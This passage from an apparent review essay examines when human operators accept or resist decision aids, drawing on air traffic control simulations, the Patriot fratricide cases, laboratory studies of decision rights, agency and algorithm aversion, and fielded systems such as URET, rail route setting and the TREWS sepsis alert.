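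The eighteen participants were students and staff from the aerospace faculty. None was a professional controller, though all had taken part in earlier experiments on the same simulator. The analysis excluded two who performed much worse than the rest. Participants steered about 11 aircraft at a time through a sector where three streams of traffic crossed. All the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and participants could change only the aircraft's headings.

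With the most sensitive trigger, advisories were on 24 per cent of the time. Participants had fewer warnings of imminent conflict than in any other condition and created fewer new conflicts than they did without advisories. Yet their workload ratings did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that they gave fewer heading instructions but had to deal with the advisories, so the total number of actions did not fall.

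According to the paper's abstract, more support increased frustration and decreased acceptance. The averages moved that way, but the paper reports no statistically significant change in either, and participants accepted about 85 per cent of the advisories. The results are statistically weak evidence of resistance.

In their comments, participants often complained that the advisories interfered with their own plans, especially when the trigger was sensitive. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on converging courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The system treated every turn as final, so it counted the first half of such a plan as a mistake and suggested a different action. IJtsma and colleagues expected professional controllers to be even more frustrated, because their plans are probably more elaborate.

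It is hard to say who was right in these disagreements. There were three additional conflicts under full automation, compared with an average of eight when people worked with the most sensitive trigger. IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the participants' additional conflicts to rejected advice, but some of these may have been intermediate steps that the participant would have resolved in time. But the only time aircraft came closer together than the rules allow was after a participant rejected an advisory.

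IJtsma and colleagues concluded that a system should not adapt its decision support in this way unless it can infer what the operator intends. They thought it more promising to help people combine information and leave the decision to them. That is a reasonable inference from the complaints, but the experiment did not test it, because no condition replaced the advisories with better information.

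How often operators must attend to a system matters in other fields too. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of automatic replanning with people supervising a network of different types of unmanned vehicles. They argued that such networks need a person to collaborate with the planner because automation is brittle, meaning it performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. But they recognised that this collaboration could cause a high workload.

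### Four steps towards full automation

In 2012, NASA ran a two-week simulation in which controllers moved in four steps from roughly current practice to automation that resolved most conflicts itself. In *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues analysed 1,076 conflicts from it. Five participants worked as radar controllers in neighbouring high-altitude sectors near Cleveland, and two worked as supervisors. Six of the seven were serving front-line managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the seventh had recently retired from that job.

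| Step | Traffic level, aircraft per sector | How the sector resolved conflicts | Solved by altitude | Solved by route or heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | Controller, by voice | 83% | 10% |
| Minimum | 22 | Controller, by voice, after testing a change on screen | 82% | 7% |
| Moderate | 27 | Controller, who could ask the computer for a solution and send it digitally to half the aircraft | 61% | 32% |
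| Maximum | 36 | Computer within set limits, controller otherwise | 19% | 75% |

At the last step, the computer detected conflicts and sent instructions to aircraft without the controllers' approval. The controllers supervised it, dealt with the problems it referred to them, and could switch it off for particular aircraft. This transferred much more authority to the computer than the Delft experiment did, but Mercer and colleagues did not study whether the controllers liked it.

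The simulation also cannot isolate the effect of automation on performance, because traffic rose at every step and had doubled by the last. The researchers increased traffic deliberately because they worried that controllers with such capable tools would otherwise have almost nothing to do. In later steps, controllers acted sooner after a conflict appeared. Mercer and colleagues suggest that automation may have freed controllers' time, or that controllers may have been trying to get ahead of the heavier traffic.

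The most useful result for the question of authority is that controllers tended to act before the computer was allowed to. The designers had set it not to respond until eight minutes before aircraft would come too close. At the last step, 66 per cent of the conflicts in the analysis appeared earlier than that, so a controller who wanted to handle one of them could do so before the computer responded. With a veto, the controller would instead have to notice the computer's proposal, judge it and object within a time limit.

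Controllers and the computer also solved conflicts differently. At the last step, controllers still used altitude for roughly a quarter or more of the common types of conflict, while the computer rarely did. A controller can stop one aircraft's climb until another has passed overhead and then let it continue, but this two-stage plan is difficult to send digitally to an aircraft's flight computer. Mercer and colleagues thought this difference in solutions could disrupt teamwork between controllers and the automation. The Delft participants had already faced a similar problem, because their system did not allow a second stage either.

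The FAA tested a more modest tool that left the decision entirely with the controller. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), twelve working controllers used a system that proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as they began to enter an instruction. Most of their ratings were favourable, and they resolved potential conflicts quickly with these advisories. But the advisories did not change their workload or the time or distance aircraft flew.

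The FAA tool was therefore popular even though it did not produce two of the benefits that usually justify such tools, while the implicit French arrangement apparently improved safety but was unpopular. Either authority or timing may explain the difference in popularity. The FAA tool's advice arrived when the controller had already turned to the aircraft it concerned, and ignoring it took no effort. Controllers did not always follow the advice, and the FAA's report gives the example of one who avoided a recommended altitude that was wrong for the aircraft's direction of flight.

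### Approval and veto

The weaker claim about operators predicts that resistance will rise somewhere around the step from management by consent to management by exception. None of these simulations isolates that step. MUFASA compared the two modes and found no difference, but its controllers seldom let the time run out.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) came closer to a real contrast. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe it as background to their own work in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants managed faults in a simulated process with one of two aids. Both aids diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do, but the second also carried out the recommended action unless the operator vetoed it.

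People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation later failed completely. This is evidence against the idea that a more powerful machine always makes its supervisor inattentive. Perhaps the veto period gave operators time to check while the machine handled the actions. But Manzey and colleagues warn that the fixed veto period put the two groups under different time pressure, and that strong practice effects make the results hard to interpret.

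Outside the laboratory, the Patriot air defence system offers both arrangements, as Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, where crews typically leave the system, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision.

In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues report that investigators had reason to examine the automatic mode. False targets could appear on operators' screens when Patriot batteries were close together. In 15 seconds, an operator could not recognise a false target or check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The US Army later described its soldiers as completely reliant on the system.

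These crews used automatic mode rather than resisting it, but that does not prove they preferred it, because the mode people use reflects what their circumstances allow as much as what they want. Commanders may have ordered it, or crews may have feared missing a ballistic missile while they waited for someone to press a button.

Operators may object to how much of the problem a tool hides, even when it leaves all the authority with them. Cummings and colleagues mention preliminary results from military personnel who tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. One gave detailed information with simple filtering, and the other narrowed the options and presented them graphically. Users thought the detailed display made them work too hard and the graphical one gave them too little information to understand the problem fully.

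### When the aid works and when it fails

Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment on a revised version of the simulation Lorenz had used. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically until something broke. The students then had to find the fault, order the right repair and keep the air breathable for the minute the repair took.

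After several hours of training, the students formed four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth had an aid that carried out the actions once the student approved the diagnosis and plan, an arrangement called management by consent. No aid could act without the student's approval, but the groups differed in how much of the remaining work the machine did.

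The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. All the groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks. The aids were available in the middle three and were always right, except on an additional fault at the end of the fourth block, which they misdiagnosed. The researchers had told the students that the aids were not perfect and had instructed them to check every diagnosis.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Carries out actions once approved |
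|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time that oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

While the aids worked, their users diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent in the group without an aid. The most automated aid produced the largest gains in speed and control and the largest fall in reported workload. When the students went back to manual work in the last block, the two groups with less automation controlled oxygen better than they had at the start. The group with the most automation did slightly worse, though Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this decline weak.

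Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its one wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference, so giving people more of the later steps to do did not protect them from a bad diagnosis. However, the best and worst aided groups differed by only two students, and with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

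As evidence that the type of aid matters, Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had help with ice forming on the aircraft. One aid only identified where the ice was, while another also told the pilots what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were right and worsened them when the aids were wrong, and the harm was greater with the aid that gave instructions.

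Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was false, but still ordered the wrong repair. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the mistake. An employer could point out that these eleven had the authority to refuse, enough information to justify refusing, and a record of having looked at it, yet they did not use that authority effectively.

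Even so, the students made fewer errors with an aid than without one. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 of the 42 students who used them followed the incorrect diagnosis. If we assume the aided students made no errors on the other 18 faults, which is nearly true, they ordered an average of about 0.4 wrong repairs each. Students without an aid averaged about 1.7. By this estimate, the aids eliminated three-quarters of the errors.

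Unaided students were wrong about 9 per cent of the time, and aided students followed the aid's diagnosis in about 43 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an aid would have to be wrong in about one case in five (0.09 divided by 0.43) before its users made as many errors as people working alone.

The rates would probably change, since people who saw the aid fail repeatedly would check it more carefully. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures had a stronger effect on how people used the aid than good experience did. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but one wrong repair that suffocates the crew is worse than several that waste a minute.

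### What an acceptance rate leaves out

A designer who chooses between management by consent and management by exception by comparing how many of the computer's proposals operators accept could be misled, even if operators behave the same way under both. Suppose that under either arrangement an operator receives 100 proposals, approves 60, rejects 10 and is too busy to answer the other 30. The computer carries out the 60 approved proposals under management by consent, and the 90 that were not rejected under management by exception. If the designer counts every proposal carried out as accepted, acceptance is 50% higher under management by exception.

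The second arrangement, management by exception, is better only if carrying out the 30 proposals that nobody judged does more good than harm. If 27 of them are good and three are bad, a bad action must do less than nine times as much harm as a good one does benefit. The acceptance rate would be the same whether a bad action wasted a minute of flight, which might meet that condition, or shot down a friendly aircraft, which would not.

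Acceptance also depends on who selects the cases. Under the explicit French arrangement, controllers gave SAINTEX only the conflicts they were content to give away, so they were bound to be fairly comfortable with what it did. When the computer chose, it could include conflicts that a controller had already half solved. Controllers' satisfaction may have differed between the two arrangements partly because the conflicts differed. An experimenter could check this by giving SAINTEX the same conflicts under both arrangements and varying only who appeared to have chosen them.

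Operators' preferences are still worth collecting, because the reasons behind them can reveal faults that the designer can fix. The French controllers complained that they could not take a conflict back, and the Delft participants said the system misread their plans. A designer who saw only the Delft acceptance rate of 85 per cent would have had little reason to ask the participants about their preferences.

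An experiment comparing two divisions of authority needs enough cases in which the operator does not answer in time and enough in which the machine is wrong. In MUFASA, operators rarely failed to answer in time, and the machine was never wrong. Manzey and colleagues included only one wrong diagnosis. Nearly half of the people who had an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, but one case was not enough to show which arrangement would best have stopped them.

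## Laboratory studies of giving up a decision

When a controller hands a conflict to a computer, their workload, authority and confidence in the solution can all change at once. Laboratory experiments can vary one of these and hold the others steady. However, the participants are mostly students or people recruited online. They seldom use a tool for more than a few hours, and they are not accountable for simulated crashes.

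### The price of a decision right

People may keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would, or because they value the right to decide. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives with an experiment. They paired participants and gave one member of each pair the right to make a choice that affected both people's earnings. The holder of this right also chose how much effort to pay for, and more effort meant a better chance of success. The holder could pass the right to the partner, but first had to state the least effort the partner would have to choose for this to be worthwhile.

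At that level of effort, the holder should not mind whether they keep the decision or give it up. Either way, they face a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers later offered the same people the same gambles with no decision attached and measured the certain sum each gamble was worth to them. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would value the two gambles equally. On average, participants valued the gamble they had demanded for giving up the decision about 17 per cent more than the gamble they would have faced by keeping it.

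If keeping a decision is worth 100 points, a person with the average premium would give it up only for an arrangement worth about 117. This supports the idea that people value authority for its own sake, but it also suggests that the preference has a limit. If the same proportion applied to errors, an operator who made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions would hand over to any aid that made fewer than about 42. The preference would matter when the operator and the aid were about equally accurate, but it would not lead anyone to refuse a much better aid.

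That conversion is crude, since a preference measured in small winnings may not apply to collisions. The partner in the experiment was also a person with their own interests, so some of the premium may reflect a dislike of being subject to someone else's will. Trained operators probably value decision rights too, perhaps more than students do, because people who like making decisions are more likely to choose such jobs. But operators usually remain legally responsible for the decisions they give up, which is a practical reason to want them back. In a control room, it would be hard to tell this motive apart from valuing the right to decide for its own sake.

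### The feeling of being in control

In psychology, "sense of agency" is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. An operator could have full authority but little sense of agency, or the reverse. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested how the sense of agency changes as an autopilot takes over more of the work.

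Researchers measured the sense of agency partly through a distortion in how people perceive time. In earlier experiments, people had judged the interval between a movement and its effect to be shorter when they moved voluntarily than when they made a similar movement involuntarily. This is called intentional binding. If it reflects the sense of agency, researchers can measure that sense without asking people about it, because people who perceive a shorter interval presumably feel more in control.

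Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. The computer always detected when another aircraft blocked the route. The remaining steps were to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. Whether the participant or the computer did these steps varied.

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Engages it |
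|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Fully automatic | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

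At each step up in automation, the delay seemed longer and participants felt less like the cause. The step from the second condition to the third is the most informative because the computer chose the heading in both. Participants lost only the work of entering it, yet they still felt less in control. Operators may therefore feel that they are losing control even when a designer automates only the execution of a decision. Automation did not affect perceived time at the shortest delay, though, a result Berberian and colleagues had not predicted.

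Later experiments give reason to doubt that the perceived interval measures agency at all. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it, with and without intentional action. The interval shrank by the same amount in both cases. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events, all equally predictable. Intervals after voluntary movements seemed no shorter than those after passive ones, but both seemed shorter than intervals after an outside event. Kong and colleagues attribute the effect to prediction and to the way the brain combines information from the senses.

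This matters for the French experiment because participants in the fully automatic condition pressed no button. They timed the delay from a light and a sound, so their task resembled the outside event in Kong's comparison. That difference could have lengthened their estimates even if they had felt fully in control. The missing button press cannot explain the differences among the other three conditions, which all included one. But participants also had less to do in the more automated conditions, and their attention may have changed along with their sense of agency.

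Berberian and colleagues defended the measure by pointing out that participants' interval estimates correlated strongly with their ratings of causation, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84. But each of these correlations rests on four points, one for each level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, a 2024 study of patients and healthy volunteers, found no significant relationship between people's binding and their scores on a questionnaire about agency. That questionnaire did not concern a particular task, so both results can be right.

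The ratings are easier to interpret but less surprising, because people who did less of the work correctly reported doing less. A trained pilot would probably give similar ratings. Those ratings would not show whether the pilot minded doing less, and the experimenters did not ask participants which arrangement they preferred. After years of daily use, engaging an autopilot may itself feel to a pilot like flying the aircraft.

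Automation can also strengthen people's sense of control. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, describe earlier work in which a computer ignored people's incorrect commands during a pointing task. Participants had less real control but felt they had more, apparently because they were performing better. Another group found that assistance strengthened the sense of agency until automation exceeded about 90 per cent, after which people could no longer credit themselves with the good results.

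Vantrepotte and colleagues also looked at acceptance. Forty people, 34 of whom were included in the analysis, judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. On some trials the computer imposed the choice. Participants rated the more reliable systems as more acceptable, although every system imposed the choice on the same proportion of trials. After each trial, they learned whether the answer had been right. An operator who rarely gets such feedback may be unable to tell a reliable system from a mediocre one, and would then rate it on other grounds.

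### Feeling responsible for a crash

People who feel less like the cause of an outcome may also feel less responsible for it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people recruited online, who watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and handed control to the participant, who had seven seconds to choose one of six actions shown or reject them all.

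A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

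Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ detectably from one another. Faas and colleagues concluded that designers can remove poor options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warned against pseudo-choices, such as one good option beside an obviously bad one.

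Participants may instead have felt responsible because they had made errors earlier, not because they had more than one option. Those with a single option made better decisions in the first nine videos, so most of them had seen fewer crashes, and fewer caused by their own mistakes. The other groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, so accuracy followed the same pattern across the groups as responsibility. Giving every group the same number of crashes would distinguish the two explanations.

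Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so if the ratings refer to it, participants with several options felt responsible for something unavoidable. Offering people several options can make them feel responsible without giving them any real power over the result, which could help an organisation shift blame onto them.

The lost responsibility did not clearly pass to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not differ either, but the results section reports a difference between the groups with one option and with six. These findings fit poorly with Woods's double-bind, in which people resist because they must answer for a machine's decision. Participants with one option could have rejected it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and they felt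 less responsible. This is closer to Woods's second response, deference, than to refusal.

An air traffic controller would probably not shed responsibility as easily as the participants did. Controllers learn in training that they answer for separation, and investigators hold them to it, whereas the participants had no such duty and faced no consequences. Being given the same single option might therefore make controllers resentful rather than relieved. They could still feel less responsible in routine cases, such as when they approve the hundredth correct proposal of the week and no investigator is likely to ask about it. This would worry a regulator more than open resistance, because the person meant to provide oversight would be present but would no longer feel that the decision was theirs.

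### A computer against a gauge

Resistance to automation could also come from a simple dislike of information from computers. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes three studies that looked for a preference for or against such information. The source of information to believe varied, but the participant made the decision in every case, despite the report's title.

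In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and in the distance to the nearest airport. The two lower reliability levels were 50 and 80 per cent. The report gives both 90 and 99 per cent for the highest.

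Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, almost exactly neutral. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. Individual scores varied. The most common were −0.33 and +0.33, which means that many students followed one source in 12 of the 18 choices and the other in 6.

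The other two studies, with 69 and 61 students, found no overall preference for the computer either, but they did find a preference for taking action. In one, students supervised a nuclear reactor, and either the computer or the gauges indicated that it was overheating while the other indicated that all was well. The average score was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. These scores mean that students responded to the alarm almost equally often whichever source it came from, shutting the reactor down in about 68 per cent of choices in the first case and 69 per cent in the second.

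Acceptance rates may therefore depend on the content of the advice as well as its source. A conflict advisory nearly always recommends acting, and some controllers may follow it for that reason. They might be slower to accept a computer's advice to leave two aircraft alone. Trained operators have procedures for when to act, which should weaken this bias towards action, but an organisation that punishes inaction more than unnecessary action would strengthen it. The finding that people have no general preference between a computer and a gauge is less useful for understanding operators, because a gauge is also a machine and the studies did not compare the computer with a colleague or with the participant's own judgement.

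People behaved less sensibly when they had to look for the other information themselves. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not.

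These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94. They still relied on it too much, so an operator's complaints about a tool are a poor guide to how carefully that operator checks it.

Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions because they fail to look at the other information, rather than discounting it after they look. That cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Manzey's life-support experiment had opened all the readings they needed. The problem seems to affect professionals too, since Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which pilots working in pairs still made such errors. Among students, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made a detectable difference, but training that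 explained the errors people tend to make with automation reduced the wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

### Aversion and appreciation

The best-known laboratory evidence of resistance concerns forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants predict outcomes such as how well business students would perform. Each participant first saw forecasts made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on those of a person, who in some experiments was the participant. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person, because they had also seen it make mistakes.

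Logg, Minson and Moore reported roughly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60, hears advice of 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

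The two results are compatible, because the experiments differed in at least two ways. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail, and they could partly follow its advice, whereas Dietvorst's had to choose one forecaster or the other. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Similarly, trust in automation would incline operators to hand over a decision, while confidence in themselves would incline them to keep it.

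Qin and colleagues (2025) combined many such comparisons in a meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the decision does not need to account for someone's individual circumstances. If either condition is missing, people tend to prefer a human. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether people are averse to algorithms in general. The 20 controllers in Bekier's interviews all said that automation could not yet do their core tasks better than people. The first condition would therefore not be met, and their resistance would need no special explanation.

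Operators resemble Dietvorst's participants more than Logg's in that they see the tool's mistakes. They also see far more of its successes, and colleagues can tell them which situations it handles badly. An error that fits a known pattern should damage their trust less than an unexplained error in a short experiment. But operators are experts, and Logg and colleagues found that experience in forecasting made people less receptive to algorithmic advice. National security professionals gave it less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

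The measure Logg used does not suit many operational decisions. A forecaster can average two numbers, but a controller who plans to turn an aircraft 20 degrees left and is advised to turn it 20 degrees right cannot sensibly average the two turns, because the result is no turn and the aircraft stays in conflict. Such decisions are closer to the all-or-nothing choice in which Dietvorst found aversion.

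### Permission to make small changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' test scores and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model. Many more of them chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few percentile points, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Because the limits kept their forecasts close to the model's, these participants also made better forecasts than people who relied on themselves.

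Some of the evidence from operators is consistent with this. The French planning controllers wanted to adjust SAINTEX's solutions, and a designer could have let them do so without giving them the whole task back. If controllers in the MUFASA experiment had been allowed to make changes, they might also have accepted some of the advisories they rejected, including replays of their own solutions that differed only in detail from their current preference.

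The size of the adjustment probably matters more in a control room than it did in the laboratory. Moving a forecast by two points can make it only slightly worse, but slightly altering a heading change that clears one aircraft by a small margin may bring it too close to another. The system would have to check each change before sending it. Trained operators would also soon learn how much their adjustments could achieve. A student who makes a few forecasts may be content with a token say in the result, but a controller who can alter a turn by only two degrees, and must answer for the whole turn, has little reason to regard the decision as their own.

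## Decision aids in daily use

Operators who have worked with a decision aid for years know where it fails, and either use it routinely or have stopped looking at it. Five systems with a record of daily use differ widely in how much the computer decides.

| System | Who uses it | What the computer does | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| URET | American en-route controllers | Predicts conflicts and tests solutions the controller proposes | Ignore it |
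| Automatic Route Setting (ARS) | British rail signallers | Chooses the order of trains and sets their routes | Set a route first, block ARS on part of the track or turn it off |
| TREWS | Hospital clinicians | Warns that a patient may have sepsis | Confirm or dismiss the warning |
| TCAS | Airline pilots | Issues an advisory to climb or descend shortly before a possible collision | Refuse if the manoeuvre would be unsafe |
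| Auto GCAS | Fighter pilots | Flies the aircraft away from the ground | Stop the manoeuvre at any time |

These cases suggest that losing authority is not the main cause of resistance. If it were, operators should have accepted URET and TREWS most readily and objected most to ARS and Auto GCAS. Pilots did object to Auto GCAS at first, but controllers neglected URET's central function and signallers let ARS set most of their routes.

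### A conflict detector that did not fit the work

The research organisation MITRE developed the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) for the FAA, which had installed it in its en-route centres by the mid-2000s. URET projected flights up to 20 minutes ahead and marked pairs it predicted would come too close. Before speaking to a pilot, a controller could enter a possible change, such as a new altitude, and see whether it would remove the conflict.

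URET analyzed information and left the choice of action to the controller, so the weaker claim predicts little resistance to it. But in *Automation Adoption and Adaptation in Air Traffic Control* (2006), Tatjana Bolic found that controllers did not use the tool as intended in conflicts, because it did not fit how they managed conflicts.

Such a mismatch could arise from small errors in the computer's forecast. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a 2 per cent error in its predicted speed puts it about three miles from its predicted position. Controllers normally have to keep en-route aircraft five miles apart. Some conflicts predicted that far ahead will therefore disappear without any action, and a controller who waits may not need to give an instruction. The forecast also depends on the flight plan in the computer. If a controller turns an aircraft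 by radio and does not type in the change, the forecast can be wrong until the system updates it.

Controllers who tried CORA in the laboratory preferred advice 10 or 15 minutes ahead, so a long warning time is not necessarily unwelcome. Some controllers also depend on conflict detectors. The UK controllers observed by Procter and Rouncefield could not have managed their traffic without one, although they also kept the decision for themselves. Evidently, two conflict detectors that both leave the decision to the controller can differ greatly in how much controllers use them.

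URET also shows that time in use can be a misleading measure of acceptance. Its electronic list replaced the paper strips on which controllers kept details of each flight, so they needed it on the screen throughout a shift, even if they never acted on its conflict warnings.

### Signallers and automatic route setting

ARS has much more authority than URET. A signaller controls the paths of trains through an area of track. When trains run late, ARS uses the timetable and a set of priority rules to decide which one goes first at a junction, then sets the route. It does this without the signaller's approval and doesn't show which route it will set next, which puts it at about level 7 on the ten-level scale.

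Balfe et al. explain in *Impact of automation* that push-button panels first removed the physical labour of signalling, and computer screens in the 1980s then made it easier to automate the decisions. A wrong decision by ARS usually causes delays rather than deaths, because a separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents both people and computers from setting conflicting routes.

Signallers who disagree with ARS have to anticipate it. They can set a route before it does or stop it from acting on one section of track. They can also turn it off completely, but earlier research found that they seldom do so except in extreme disruption.

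Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, measured how signallers divided their time between these activities. They watched 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS, in four control centres. During 24 late-afternoon sessions of 90 minutes each, an observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
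|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Quiet time, including conversation and tea | 22% | 4% | 66% |

The signaller chose not to use ARS in only one session. This is strong evidence that operators can tolerate a machine that makes decisions, although the signallers' employer had installed ARS and they probably had too much traffic to set every route comfortably by hand.

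The operators used ARS even though they had reservations about it. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted it, and three strongly disagreed. All of them thought it performed well in normal running, but they thought it performed badly during disruption, when they most needed help. Most considered it less competent than themselves.

Lee and Moray's comparison of trust and self-confidence predicts that signallers who trust themselves more than Automatic Route Setting (ARS) will choose manual control. The prediction may fail here because it assumes a choice between manual and automatic control, whereas signallers can let ARS set twenty routes and set the next one themselves. They can trust ARS in some situations and not in others, so a single rating of trust doesn't describe how they use it.

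Balfe and her colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most on each workstation with those who intervened least. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they expressed more overall trust in it. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of its competence, which had mattered most in laboratory studies such as Muir and Moray's. Balfe and her colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than competence in real systems, where equipment is already reliable and staff are well trained.

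This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the comparison was between only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Also, 19 statements and three kinds of activity gave 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would reach significance by chance. Nine reached significance, seven of them for intervention, so chance probably does not explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some individual results.

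The signallers may also have agreed about how competent ARS is, which would explain why competence did not separate the groups. If they all say that ARS works well in normal running and badly in disruption, their answers cannot explain why some intervene more than others. Competence could still explain why they all take over when trains are badly delayed.

The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Signallers who understand ARS may intervene less because they can predict what it will do, or they may understand it better because intervening less has given them more chances to watch it handle a situation to the end. Researchers could test this by training some signallers to understand ARS better and checking whether they then intervened less than the others.

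Some of the variation occurs within the same person. One signaller intervened far more in one of two sessions at the same workstation, though both reportedly ran smoothly. Westin's controllers also rejected some of their own earlier solutions.

"Disuse", the study's term for these interventions, is too strong, because nobody measured whether the trains would have run better if the signaller had waited. A signaller might be right to overrule the standard priority, knowing that a late train's passengers have a connection to catch, or might intervene out of habit and add two minutes to everyone's journey. Either case would appear in the records as a few seconds of intervention.

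### A hospital warning that doctors can dismiss

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns clinicians, who examine the evidence and decide what to do. It does not diagnose the patient or order antibiotics. The clinicians' position resembles that of a controller with a conflict detector, although they are not strictly supervising an automatic process.

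*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports on the system's use in five hospitals over two years. The system identified 82 per cent of the sepsis cases that the researchers found afterwards. Doctors or other clinicians with similar authority evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those.

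Of every 100 alerts, clinicians looked at 89 and confirmed about 34. Whether this counts as acceptance depends on the definition. They were clearly willing to use the system, since they responded to nearly all its alerts, but they rejected most of its suggestions. A system meant to catch sepsis early will flag many patients who do not have it, so they may have been right to reject so many, and a confirmation rate of 90 per cent could have been more worrying.

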